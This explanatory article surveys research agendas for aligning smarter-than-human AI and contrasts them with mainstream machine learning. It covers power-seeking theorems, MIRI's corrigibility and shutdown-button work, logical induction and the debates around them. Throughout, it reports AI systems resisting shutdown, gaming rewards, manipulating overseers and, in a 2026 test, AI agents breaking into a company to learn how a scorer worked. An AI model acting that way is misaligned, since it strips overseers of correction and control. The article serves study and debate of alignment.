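# Research agendas for making smarter-than-human AI beneficial, and how they differ from mainstream machine learning

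## What machine learning research does, and why some researchers study systems smarter than people

Research on making smarter-than-human AI beneficial is a field on the border of computer science, mathematics and philosophy. It concerns AI systems that would outperform the best people at most intellectual tasks. Its central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Since 2014, several groups have published research agendas in which they list open questions, give reasons for choosing them and propose a way of working on them. Smarter-than-human systems would probably come out of machine learning, the branch of AI that already produces chatbots, image classifiers and game-playing programs, but the agendas include questions that machine learning researchers seldom ask.

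### How mainstream machine learning works

Machine learning researchers train programs on examples instead of writing rules for a task. To make a program that reads handwritten digits, a researcher collects images of digits labelled with the right answers and builds a network with many adjustable numbers. She then chooses an objective, the quantity that training should maximise, such as the share of digits the network names correctly or a smoother substitute for it. A training procedure runs the network on one image after another, each time adjusting the numbers in the direction that would have improved the objective. Afterwards she tests the network on held-out images, which were not used in training, because a network that had only memorised its examples would do perfectly on the old images and badly on new ones.

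A dataset becomes a benchmark when many groups train on the same data and report scores on the same held-out set, which lets anyone rank their methods. The digit collection MNIST was a benchmark for years, and a public leaderboard still tracks results on it, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions, but researchers now justify a new algorithm mainly by showing that it beats the best earlier score, which the theorist Moritz Hardt calls the "iron rule" of the field. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the practice from the UCI repository, a set of datasets that David Aha put online as a graduate student, to the ImageNet competition in image classification, which ran from 2010 until 2017 and established the reputation of deep learning (training networks with many layers).

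Mainstream machine learning, meaning the work that appears at the field's general conferences, values measured performance on shared tasks. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that Birhane and colleagues looked for the values behind 100 highly cited papers and found performance in 87% of them. Some researchers in the field dislike this emphasis. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that chance variation between training runs can be larger than a reported gain, and that a method's rank often depends more on the test set than on the method.

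A held-out score also only indicates how well a system will do on data of the same kind. Melanie Mitchell (2022), in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, describes an image classifier that did suspiciously well because it ignored the images and went by how long each file took to open. The classes were stored in different databases with slightly different access times, so testing on more held-out images from those databases would have confirmed the good score. A difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which the software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases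 in hospitals and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Much subtler shifts can also reduce accuracy. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) recounts that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image collection, the models became less accurate, though their ranking stayed the same.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns to favour the actions that earn more. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. What a system learns depends heavily on how the reward is defined. One programmer wanted his Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba learned to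 drive backwards, which avoided the penalty because the front bumper no longer hit anything. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

For some tasks, nobody can write down a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), researchers instead ask people to compare outputs, train a second network to predict their judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Researchers taught a robot to do backflips by showing people short clips of its attempts and asking which one looked best. The same method later helped to turn language models into usable chatbots. None of these techniques reveals what the finished network computes internally. Interpretability researchers study this, and have had some clear successes on small parts of networks. Olah and colleagues (2020), for example, found edge-detecting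 units in one image classifier after another.

### The argument for a separate problem

People worried about machines surpassing human ability before any of these methods existed. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if people cannot interfere with a fast machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than any person at such tasks could design even better machines, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion.

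The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed such remarks into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that an intelligent agent, whatever its final goal, will tend to protect itself and gather resources whenever doing so makes achieving that goal more likely. Later writers have expanded and trimmed the argument, but most versions have five steps.

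Training and testing both require someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. The people who rated backflips only had to watch them. Comparing two drug designs, or two 200-page proofs, takes expertise, time and perhaps a laboratory. When the system is better at the task than every available expert, raters can't be relied on to spot flaws, and they will reward answers that look right. RLHF can still be run under those conditions, but it trains the system to satisfy the rater, which matches doing the task well only to the extent that the rater is hard to fool.

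Some objectives only approximate what people want. Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment longer than almost anyone, explains the problem in his talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey also cares about other outcomes. He would lose 10 points if the workshop flooded and a million if someone died. Since the broom can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, it maximises its expected score by driving up the probability that it is. Suppose the broom has three plans. The weights here are MIRI's and the probabilities are invented. Mickey's value is the chance of a full cauldron minus ten times the chance of a flood.

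| Plan | Chance the cauldron is full | Chance of a flood | Broom's score | Value to Mickey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill to the brim and stop | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Add spare buckets in case of a leak | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.499 |
| Keep pouring all night | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.9999 | −8.0001 |

If the broom has little time to search, it finds only the first plan, and nobody notices that its objective differs from Mickey's. If it searches more widely, it finds the third plan, which gains it less than a hundredth of a point and loses Mickey almost nine. The broom doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen, and its goal doesn't change.

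Adding a flood penalty to the broom's score would fix this example, because the broom too would then choose the first plan. But Mickey's full list of preferences is very long, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has pointed out that a system optimising an objective that covers only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. Not every proxy fails in this way. The failure occurs when a wider search finds plans that score well for the wrong reasons, and even a weak search can find them. MIRI cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a simple evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit did not use the capacitor on the chip. Instead, it used its tracks as a radio to replay an oscillating signal from the test device.

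A smarter system might well work out what Mickey meant, but that knowledge would sit in its model of the world, and nothing guarantees that it would change the system's objective. According to MIRI, there is pressure to correct a false belief about the world because it lowers the system's score, but no such pressure to correct a wrong objective, because the system measures its success by that objective. Soares's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet it produced creatures who care about love, food and beauty directly and who invented birth control. This is a single case, from a process much cruder than engineering, so it shows that creatures can end up with goals other than the one they were selected for, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is.

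Instrumental goals make the gap harder to close. An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any final goal, such as money, or staying switched on. Russell's example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee: if a person might switch it off and the robot can prevent this, then preventing it is part of the best plan, with no instinct for survival anywhere in the design. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned the intuition into theorems. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. In this model they define the power of a state s as

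power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the highest total reward an agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being there already, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end collects whatever that one state pays, so the power there is 1/2. An agent that can still choose between two states to settle in takes the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

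The main theorem is about how many reward functions favour each action. It applies to shutdown if everything an agent could do after shutdown has a counterpart among the things it could do while running, and the running agent also has further options. Swapping the rewards of the matching states then turns any reward function under which shutdown is best into one under which staying on is best. The reverse swap does not always turn a reward function that favours staying on into one that favours shutdown, so most reward functions favour staying on. In the simplest case, with one "off" state, three other equally reachable end states and rewards assigned at random, shutdown is best a quarter of the time.

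Turner and colleagues' theorem covers optimal policies, meaning agents that always choose perfectly for their reward, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. Developers also don't pick rewards at random. A chapter of Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. The original result shows that the layout of an environment can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, without anyone building in a human-like drive.

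If a system has reasons to resist correction and the ability to act on them, some failures may be impossible to fix. Software companies mostly fix mistakes after release. MIRI compares the problem to running a space probe, which engineers can update only while its antenna, receiver and update software all work. A smarter-than-human system that resisted correction would be like a probe with a broken receiver, and testing it beforehand would help only if the tests resembled the real situation. This is distribution shift again, except that nobody could collect data from the failure and retrain.

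Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that when to start worrying about a problem depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem arrives. Mathematical theories often take decades to mature. MIRI adds that early work could influence which kinds of AI people build, which matters because some designs may be much easier to align than others. This last step in the argument relies on guesses about dates, and it would do little to persuade anyone sure that smarter-than-human systems are a century away.

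### Objections

Some critics think this work is premature. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 public exchange in which Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, said that until there was some visible path to autonomous systems of non-trivial intelligence, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". The objection is serious because researchers who cannot see a design may solve problems that the eventual design does not have. Yoshua Bengio, like LeCun a pioneer of deep learning, agreed that much about future systems was unknown but thought it was not too early to start. LeCun's objection is stronger against detailed theories of particular architectures than against work on general questions, such as how to judge an answer one could not have produced.

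The exchange began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article in which the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun raised a different objection, that intelligence does not imply a wish for power. They argued that people link the two because human ancestors were social primates, among whom intelligence helped to win dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, they said, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one. Russell replied with the example of the coffee robot. LeCun answered that the robot's reason to survive ends once it has delivered the coffee, that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, that they could add new terms to the objective when problems surfaced, and that a second machine built for the purpose could neutralise one that misbehaved. He also mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising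 click-throughs some years before. Russell responded that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said nobody would be foolish enough to do.

LeCun mostly grants the coffee argument and turns the dispute into an engineering question of whether people can specify and revise objectives well enough. Bengio's summary was much the same, and he suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem while Russell was not. The broom example bears on LeCun's first answer, because a system that is never quite sure it has finished still has a reason to stay on. His point about revising objectives is stronger, and it holds as long as the system lets people revise them. In a later *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner often sided with Russell and Bengio but found confusion on all sides, and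 warned that the exchange could disorient newcomers.

Mitchell objects to the orthogonality thesis itself. In her Quanta Magazine column, she argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone can insert goals. In her view, human intelligence is closely tied to values, a sense of self and a social setting, and she expects that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through an upbringing of its own. It seems contradictory to her that a machine could surpass people at everything yet still take "make paper clips" with idiotic literalness. Defenders reply that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. One can write a program that searches for actions with a high cauldron score, and improving the search does not change how actions are scored.

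Neither side has shown much about the systems people will actually build. Language models lend Mitchell some support, because nobody writes a goal into their code; whatever they pursue comes from human text and further training. But if goals form during training, developers cannot tell what they are from the objective they wrote, and finding out what a system has learned to pursue becomes a separate research problem. Mitchell does not dismiss alignment, but she thinks it needs a scientific theory of intelligence first.

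Narayanan and Kapoor object to this whole framing, and their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their thesis that many steps separate an AI capability from its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, so people have many chances to intervene. They argue that even self-improving AI would face external limits, such as regulation, institutions and the cost of experiments, that it could not remove by improving its own design. They also hold that people can control AI without aligning it and without a scientific breakthrough, through auditing, monitoring and ordinary security rules like giving each program only the access it needs. As a test of their view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained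 people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interest.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI research to speed itself up within years, accepts that control is valuable while systems are near human level, because it gives people more time. Its members doubt that control would hold against a much more capable adversary. They compare the problem to securing an email account, which a good password can protect from ordinary criminals but not from a national intelligence service. They also think the boldest users set the speed of adoption, and cite a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post, argues that gradual effects don't make AI a normal technology, because the effects may come slowly at first and still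 be unlike anything before. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may nonetheless be right about policy.

Their forecast on persuasion now looks somewhat weaker. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems beat debate champions at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This doesn't contradict the forecast's exact wording, because giving to a cause is not quite acting against one's own interest. The disagreement about control depends on whether anyone will build systems that can plan how to evade their auditors. If nobody does, ordinary security engineering may well be enough.

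Several premises of the general argument became less hypothetical in 2026. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks no longer give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours of skilled human work. Experts now see outputs that they cannot quickly judge. For example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and warned that the results without machine-checkable proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Reward hacking also now occurs outside toy examples. OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July, and METR (August 2026) judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Learning how the scorer worked is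 a narrow instrumental goal, well short of a general tendency to gather power. The claim that some failures would be irreversible still rests on argument.

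## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda: a mathematical theory of agents

MIRI published its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), at the end of 2014. It divides the task of making a smarter-than-human system beneficial into three challenges. The system has to pursue its goals reliably, the goals have to be good ones, and the system has to help its programmers correct it, because early versions will contain mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal explanation of why the system would keep behaving well in situations its programmers had never imagined, and would not have been satisfied with a system that only appeared to meet these challenges.

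They illustrate this with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step a machine takes is determined by the one before, while a position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly. It would follow every possible line of play to its end, then work backwards to find the best first move. This search is far too large to carry out, but it defines the perfect play that practical chess programs approximate. Without that definition, a programmer would find it hard to justify confidence in any shortcut.

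MIRI's researchers wanted a similar definition for intelligent agents in general, so they asked which problems would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. A solution that is allowed to use unlimited computation is easier to find than a practical one. Soares argued that if nobody can describe even the easier solution, people are still confused about the problem itself, and faster computers won't help.

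### Which problems, and why

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems by four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that people could make progress on it before anyone had a design for a smarter-than-human system. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which is important but already has an active research community. It had to focus more on alignment than on capability. Finally, it had to be a problem that people could not safely leave to later AI systems. An automated engineer could do useful work on computer vision, for example, because better vision helps with almost any goal, but people could not safely rely on a system with reasons to deceive its programmers to design a successor without those reasons.

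The third criterion is the hardest to apply. Soares and Fallenstein admit that some of their topics look like general AI theory and might help people build capable systems of any kind. They argue that the theory would help more with alignment, but they had no way to test this.

The largest part of the agenda, called highly reliable agent designs, covers four topics, beginning with realistic world-models. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that receives a stream of bits, considers every computer program that could have produced them, gives simpler programs more weight, and predicts the next bit. Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds actions and a reward. Both learners are separate from the world they learn about and interact with it only through fixed channels, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world. AIXI's reward also depends on its observations, so its best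 plan may be to take control of its input channel and feed itself observations that give high reward.

Suppose the designers instead ask for diamond, which they define as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. The system's model of the world is a program, and somebody has to specify which parts of it count as atoms. If the system then discovers quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that matches the definition. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem.

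Decision theory, the second topic, has a gap when the agent is a deterministic program. Such a program will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what "would happen" if it took another. The agenda's example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that treats the copy's move as fixed while comparing its own options will defect, and so will the copy. But the copy always makes the same move as the program, so they can only both cooperate or both defect. No accepted theory covered this case in general, let alone an opponent that matches the program only 98% of the time.

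The other two topics are logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of things one already knows. Vingean reflection is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, and is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard such agents are to predict.

The two smaller parts of the agenda are error tolerance and value specification. Error tolerance includes corrigibility (a system's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down) and ways to limit a system's impact on the world. Value specification is the study of how a system could learn people's preferences from examples, since there are too many to list. If the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, a system might classify simple mechanical puppets with happy faces as equally good. Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask how a system could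 detect what its examples leave ambiguous and ask its operators about it.

### The Löbian obstacle

An AI system that builds a smarter successor cannot check every action the successor will take, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, and MIRI's researchers found that this is difficult even in a very simple model.

In the model, parent and successor use the same formal theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Each agent acts only after it has proved in T that the action is safe. Suppose the successor might open a valve. The parent would like to reason as follows:

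1. The successor opens the valve only if T proves that opening it is safe.
2. If T proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening it is safe.
3. So if the successor opens the valve, that is safe.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 is harder to establish, even though the parent relies on T for its own decisions. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S. The parent can therefore use step 2 only for actions that it can prove safe by itself. To use it for every action, the parent would have to prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

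The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which arithmetic allows: "If T proves L, then opening the valve is safe." Assume that T proves step 2, and reason inside T. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical, and from these two facts T proves that opening the valve is safe. By step 2, opening it is safe. So if T proves L, then opening the valve is safe, which is L itself. T has therefore proved L. T then also proves that it proves L, so it proves that opening the valve is safe. The argument uses no facts about the valve. Replacing the claim about the valve with "0 = 1" gives Gödel's theorem that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

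A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory if the parent's theory includes an extra axiom that the weaker one is sound. But the successor then needs a still weaker theory for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the last, whereas a self-improving system would need each generation to prove more. Researchers call an agent that can approve successors built to its own standard a tiling agent. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where people discussed much of this work, defines the Löbian obstacle as the inability to form this kind of trust.

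The theorem rules out one way of justifying trust in a successor, but it does not imply that the successor would do anything harmful. It is also limited to agents that act only on proofs, and practical AI systems do not work that way. Soares and Fallenstein accept this but expect that a system might require something close to proof before it rewrites itself. They also report that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

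### Logical induction

A person can be unsure what a computer will output because she doesn't know its input. She can also be unsure when she knows both the program and the input but hasn't worked out the answer, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Ordinary probability theory deals only with the first kind of uncertainty. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that it is, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

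*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) models the reasoner as a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price each day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes new theorems. Traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell, and the time they take can grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of the day.

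A trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all these labellings, its losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no upper limit. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of one sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader who buys one share at 40 and sells it at 60 makes 20 cents on every swing and never has more than 40 cents at risk. A logical inductor's prices cannot be exploited this way, so each price must eventually converge. A trader counts as exploiting the market only if its possible losses are limited. A trader who bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would also profit from each swing, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count.

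Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets this condition. It goes through a list of all the traders, adding more of them to a single trading firm each day and giving each a budget. Every day it finds prices at which the firm's trades would earn almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. This keeps the firm's total profit limited. If any of its traders could profit without limit, the firm would too, so no trader can profit without limit.

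Many good properties follow from this condition. If a program only produces outputs in a certain range, a logical inductor learns to expect this long before it could run the program on each input. It gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided no fast method predicts the digits. It has accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities without running into the paradoxes of self-reference, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. That last property partly answers the Löbian obstacle, but it covers only a reasoner's trust in its own later probabilities, and a parent that builds a different agent also has to trust what that agent will do.

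The result is much less useful as engineering. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes resources and does not make decisions, even about what to think about next. Most of its guarantees also hold only in the long run. They prove that no program can compute, for every provable sentence, a date after which its price will stay close to $1, because such a program could settle whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible. The guarantees therefore offer very little to an engineer who wants assurance about one system in one particular year. Logical induction is more like Shannon's game tree, in that it provides a definition of good reasoning for practical methods to approximate.

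### A shutdown button

To study corrigibility, MIRI's researchers wanted to write down a utility function (a score for outcomes, which the agent maximises on average) for an agent with a shutdown button. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent anyone from pressing it, and not cause anyone to press it. Any subsystems or successors it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

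They reject adding a penalty for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for tricks that the penalty's definition missed. They also doubt that making an agent uncertain about its goal would make it corrigible. For example, an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but unsure what satisfies them, would study which drugs work best and resist anyone who tried to stop it from handing them out. Other researchers later examined the idea of goal uncertainty in the off-switch game.

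In their three-step model, the agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers supply a normal utility function U_N and a shutdown utility function U_S, which rewards shutting down. If the agent expects less utility from shutdown than from normal operation, it will try to prevent shutdown. If it expects more, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

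The natural answer is to make the two cases pay the same. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed this for an AI system watched by someone with a finger on a detonator, and Soares and colleagues adapt his technique. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S + f(a), where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

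Here E[U_N | not pressed; a] is the normal utility the agent can expect if it does a and nobody presses the button, and the other term is the shutdown utility it can expect if it does a and somebody does. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 1, the correction f is 9, and the agent expects 10 either way. If it wins a lottery and normal operation becomes worth 100, the correction rises to 99. The agent will not give up any utility to change the chance that someone presses the button, and if someone does, it shuts down.

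The construction fails the condition about subsystems. Suppose the agent is writing software for cranes, and making them halt on command lowers its normal utility by 0.01. If the cranes don't halt, a shutdown is a disaster with a utility of −1,000. These numbers are invented, but the failure follows from a theorem that Soares and colleagues prove.

| Cranes | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Correction f | Total if someone presses the button |
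|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | 9.99 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The correction compensates the agent for the disaster, so the agent saves the 0.01 and builds cranes that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to fix, because such compensation is central to the technique. The example also shows a tension between their conditions, since an agent that spends effort on its successors' shutdown behaviour is no longer purely pursuing its normal goal.

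The agent also has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only on heads, so the expected normal utility, given that the button isn't pressed, would be 10. The correction would make tails worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that could not reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues suggest that a better theory of counterfactuals might remove this fault, which connects the shutdown problem to the agenda's work on decision theory.

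Other researchers dropped one of the conditions. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a system shutdown as its final goal, so that if it escapes human control it switches itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this danger is less serious than it looks, though the proposal doesn't remove it.

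### Dewey's critique and the replies

In 2017 Daniel Dewey published his doubts about highly reliable agent designs. He led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had funded MIRI. He agreed that AIXI and standard decision theory were unsatisfying, and that some mistakes in an advanced system could be catastrophic. But he thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10% chance once he accounted for other research.

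He mainly doubted that the theory would describe real systems. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, although AIXI had been available for years. One might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's learner and still learn nothing about how the network fails.

Dewey also counted the theory's lack of supporters against it. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and based on the reviews, its staff saw little potential in the work compared with other ways of reducing the same risks. Dewey did not treat the lack of support as conclusive, because MIRI's decision theory also had few supporters among philosophers and he thought it was very good philosophy.

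Dewey preferred to train systems on human examples and judgements of reasoning, drawing on the ideas of Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI. Christiano argued that such a system would not need to understand human preferences perfectly, because even a rough understanding would lead it to ask people before acting and to avoid manipulating them. Dewey still favoured funding some of MIRI's theoretical work, partly because hardly anyone else would.

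Soares replied that he worried about early design choices that look small, and that he neither expected every bug to cause a catastrophe nor demanded a proof that a system was safe. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers are still fixing the resulting security holes. He thought AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used, and that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents. Another participant compared the theory to temporal logic, which engineers use to state how programs that share data should behave. Temporal logic describes only part of a system, but it prevents mistakes that are otherwise very hard to avoid.

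Someone else objected that Christiano's approach looked more promising mainly because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, and that the problems he faced would also arise in MIRI's approach, since Solomonoff's learner has reliability problems similar to those in machine learning.

Part of the difficulty was that supporters of the theory made different claims for it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separate four. The weakest is that the research is incidentally useful. A stronger one is that nobody can align advanced systems while people remain confused about what an agent is. The other two are that the research will produce a theory precise enough to build at least one safe system, and that it will produce one precise enough to predict any system. Dewey's doubts about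 neural networks count most against the last claim. The claim about confusion is much harder to test because it does not specify what a successful result would look like.

Events have favoured Dewey's view of the form advanced AI would take. Most of his remaining hope for the theory depended on advanced systems not resembling the machine learning of 2017, but the leading systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks. Soares and Fallenstein had allowed for that outcome. They thought people might well build very capable systems using methods they barely understood, and that such systems would be unlikely to be aligned. The success of neural networks is not evidence against that second claim.

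### What became of the programme

MIRI added a second agenda in 2016 that starts from machine learning. In 2019, its researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant restated the original problems in *Embedded Agency*. The institute had also begun a newer line of research, most of it unpublished, but by the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that it was not working.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left that June to work independently. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

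A few people continue the mathematics outside MIRI. Vanessa Kosoy is developing a theory of agents from the mathematics of learning, and Demski has recruited collaborators to work on tiling. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes from 2025 or later, considers agents that compare expected values instead of searching for proofs and that cannot perfectly predict their own later choices. In the notes' proof, errors in these predictions carry through to the final result without growing. These errors stop being an obstacle only if they shrink to zero as the agent learns, which the proof does not guarantee.

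## Two agendas of 2016 that start from machine learning

In 2015 more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting research on making AI robust and beneficial. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) provided the letter's list of research topics and sorted the technical ones under four headings: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against intruders, and control (if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?). Its example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which keeps dumping out the dirt it has collected and cleaning it up again. Each heading has a short-term part, about systems such as self-driving cars, and a long-term part, about systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues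 did not claim that such systems were close. They compared the long-term research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down.

In the summer of 2016, two groups published narrower agendas about machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI, listed eight research areas. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed five problems. The groups were in contact, and Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, supplied many of the first ideas for MIRI's list. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), agent foundations starts with the problems people understand least, whereas *Concrete Problems* starts with the long-term problems that apply most to current systems, because those are the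 easiest to connect to existing research. MIRI placed its new agenda somewhere in between.

### MIRI's second agenda

In May, MIRI had assigned half of its research team to the project, to study what would happen if methods like current machine learning led to general AI (MIRI 2016). Jessica Taylor, who led the work, gave its three assumptions in a talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The first is that future AI systems will resemble more powerful versions of present ones. The second is that general AI will arrive fairly soon, perhaps within a couple of decades. The third is that it is a good idea to build task-directed systems, which do a fairly concrete job such as curing cancer or building a million houses, instead of systems that work out what humanity would want on reflection and then do it.

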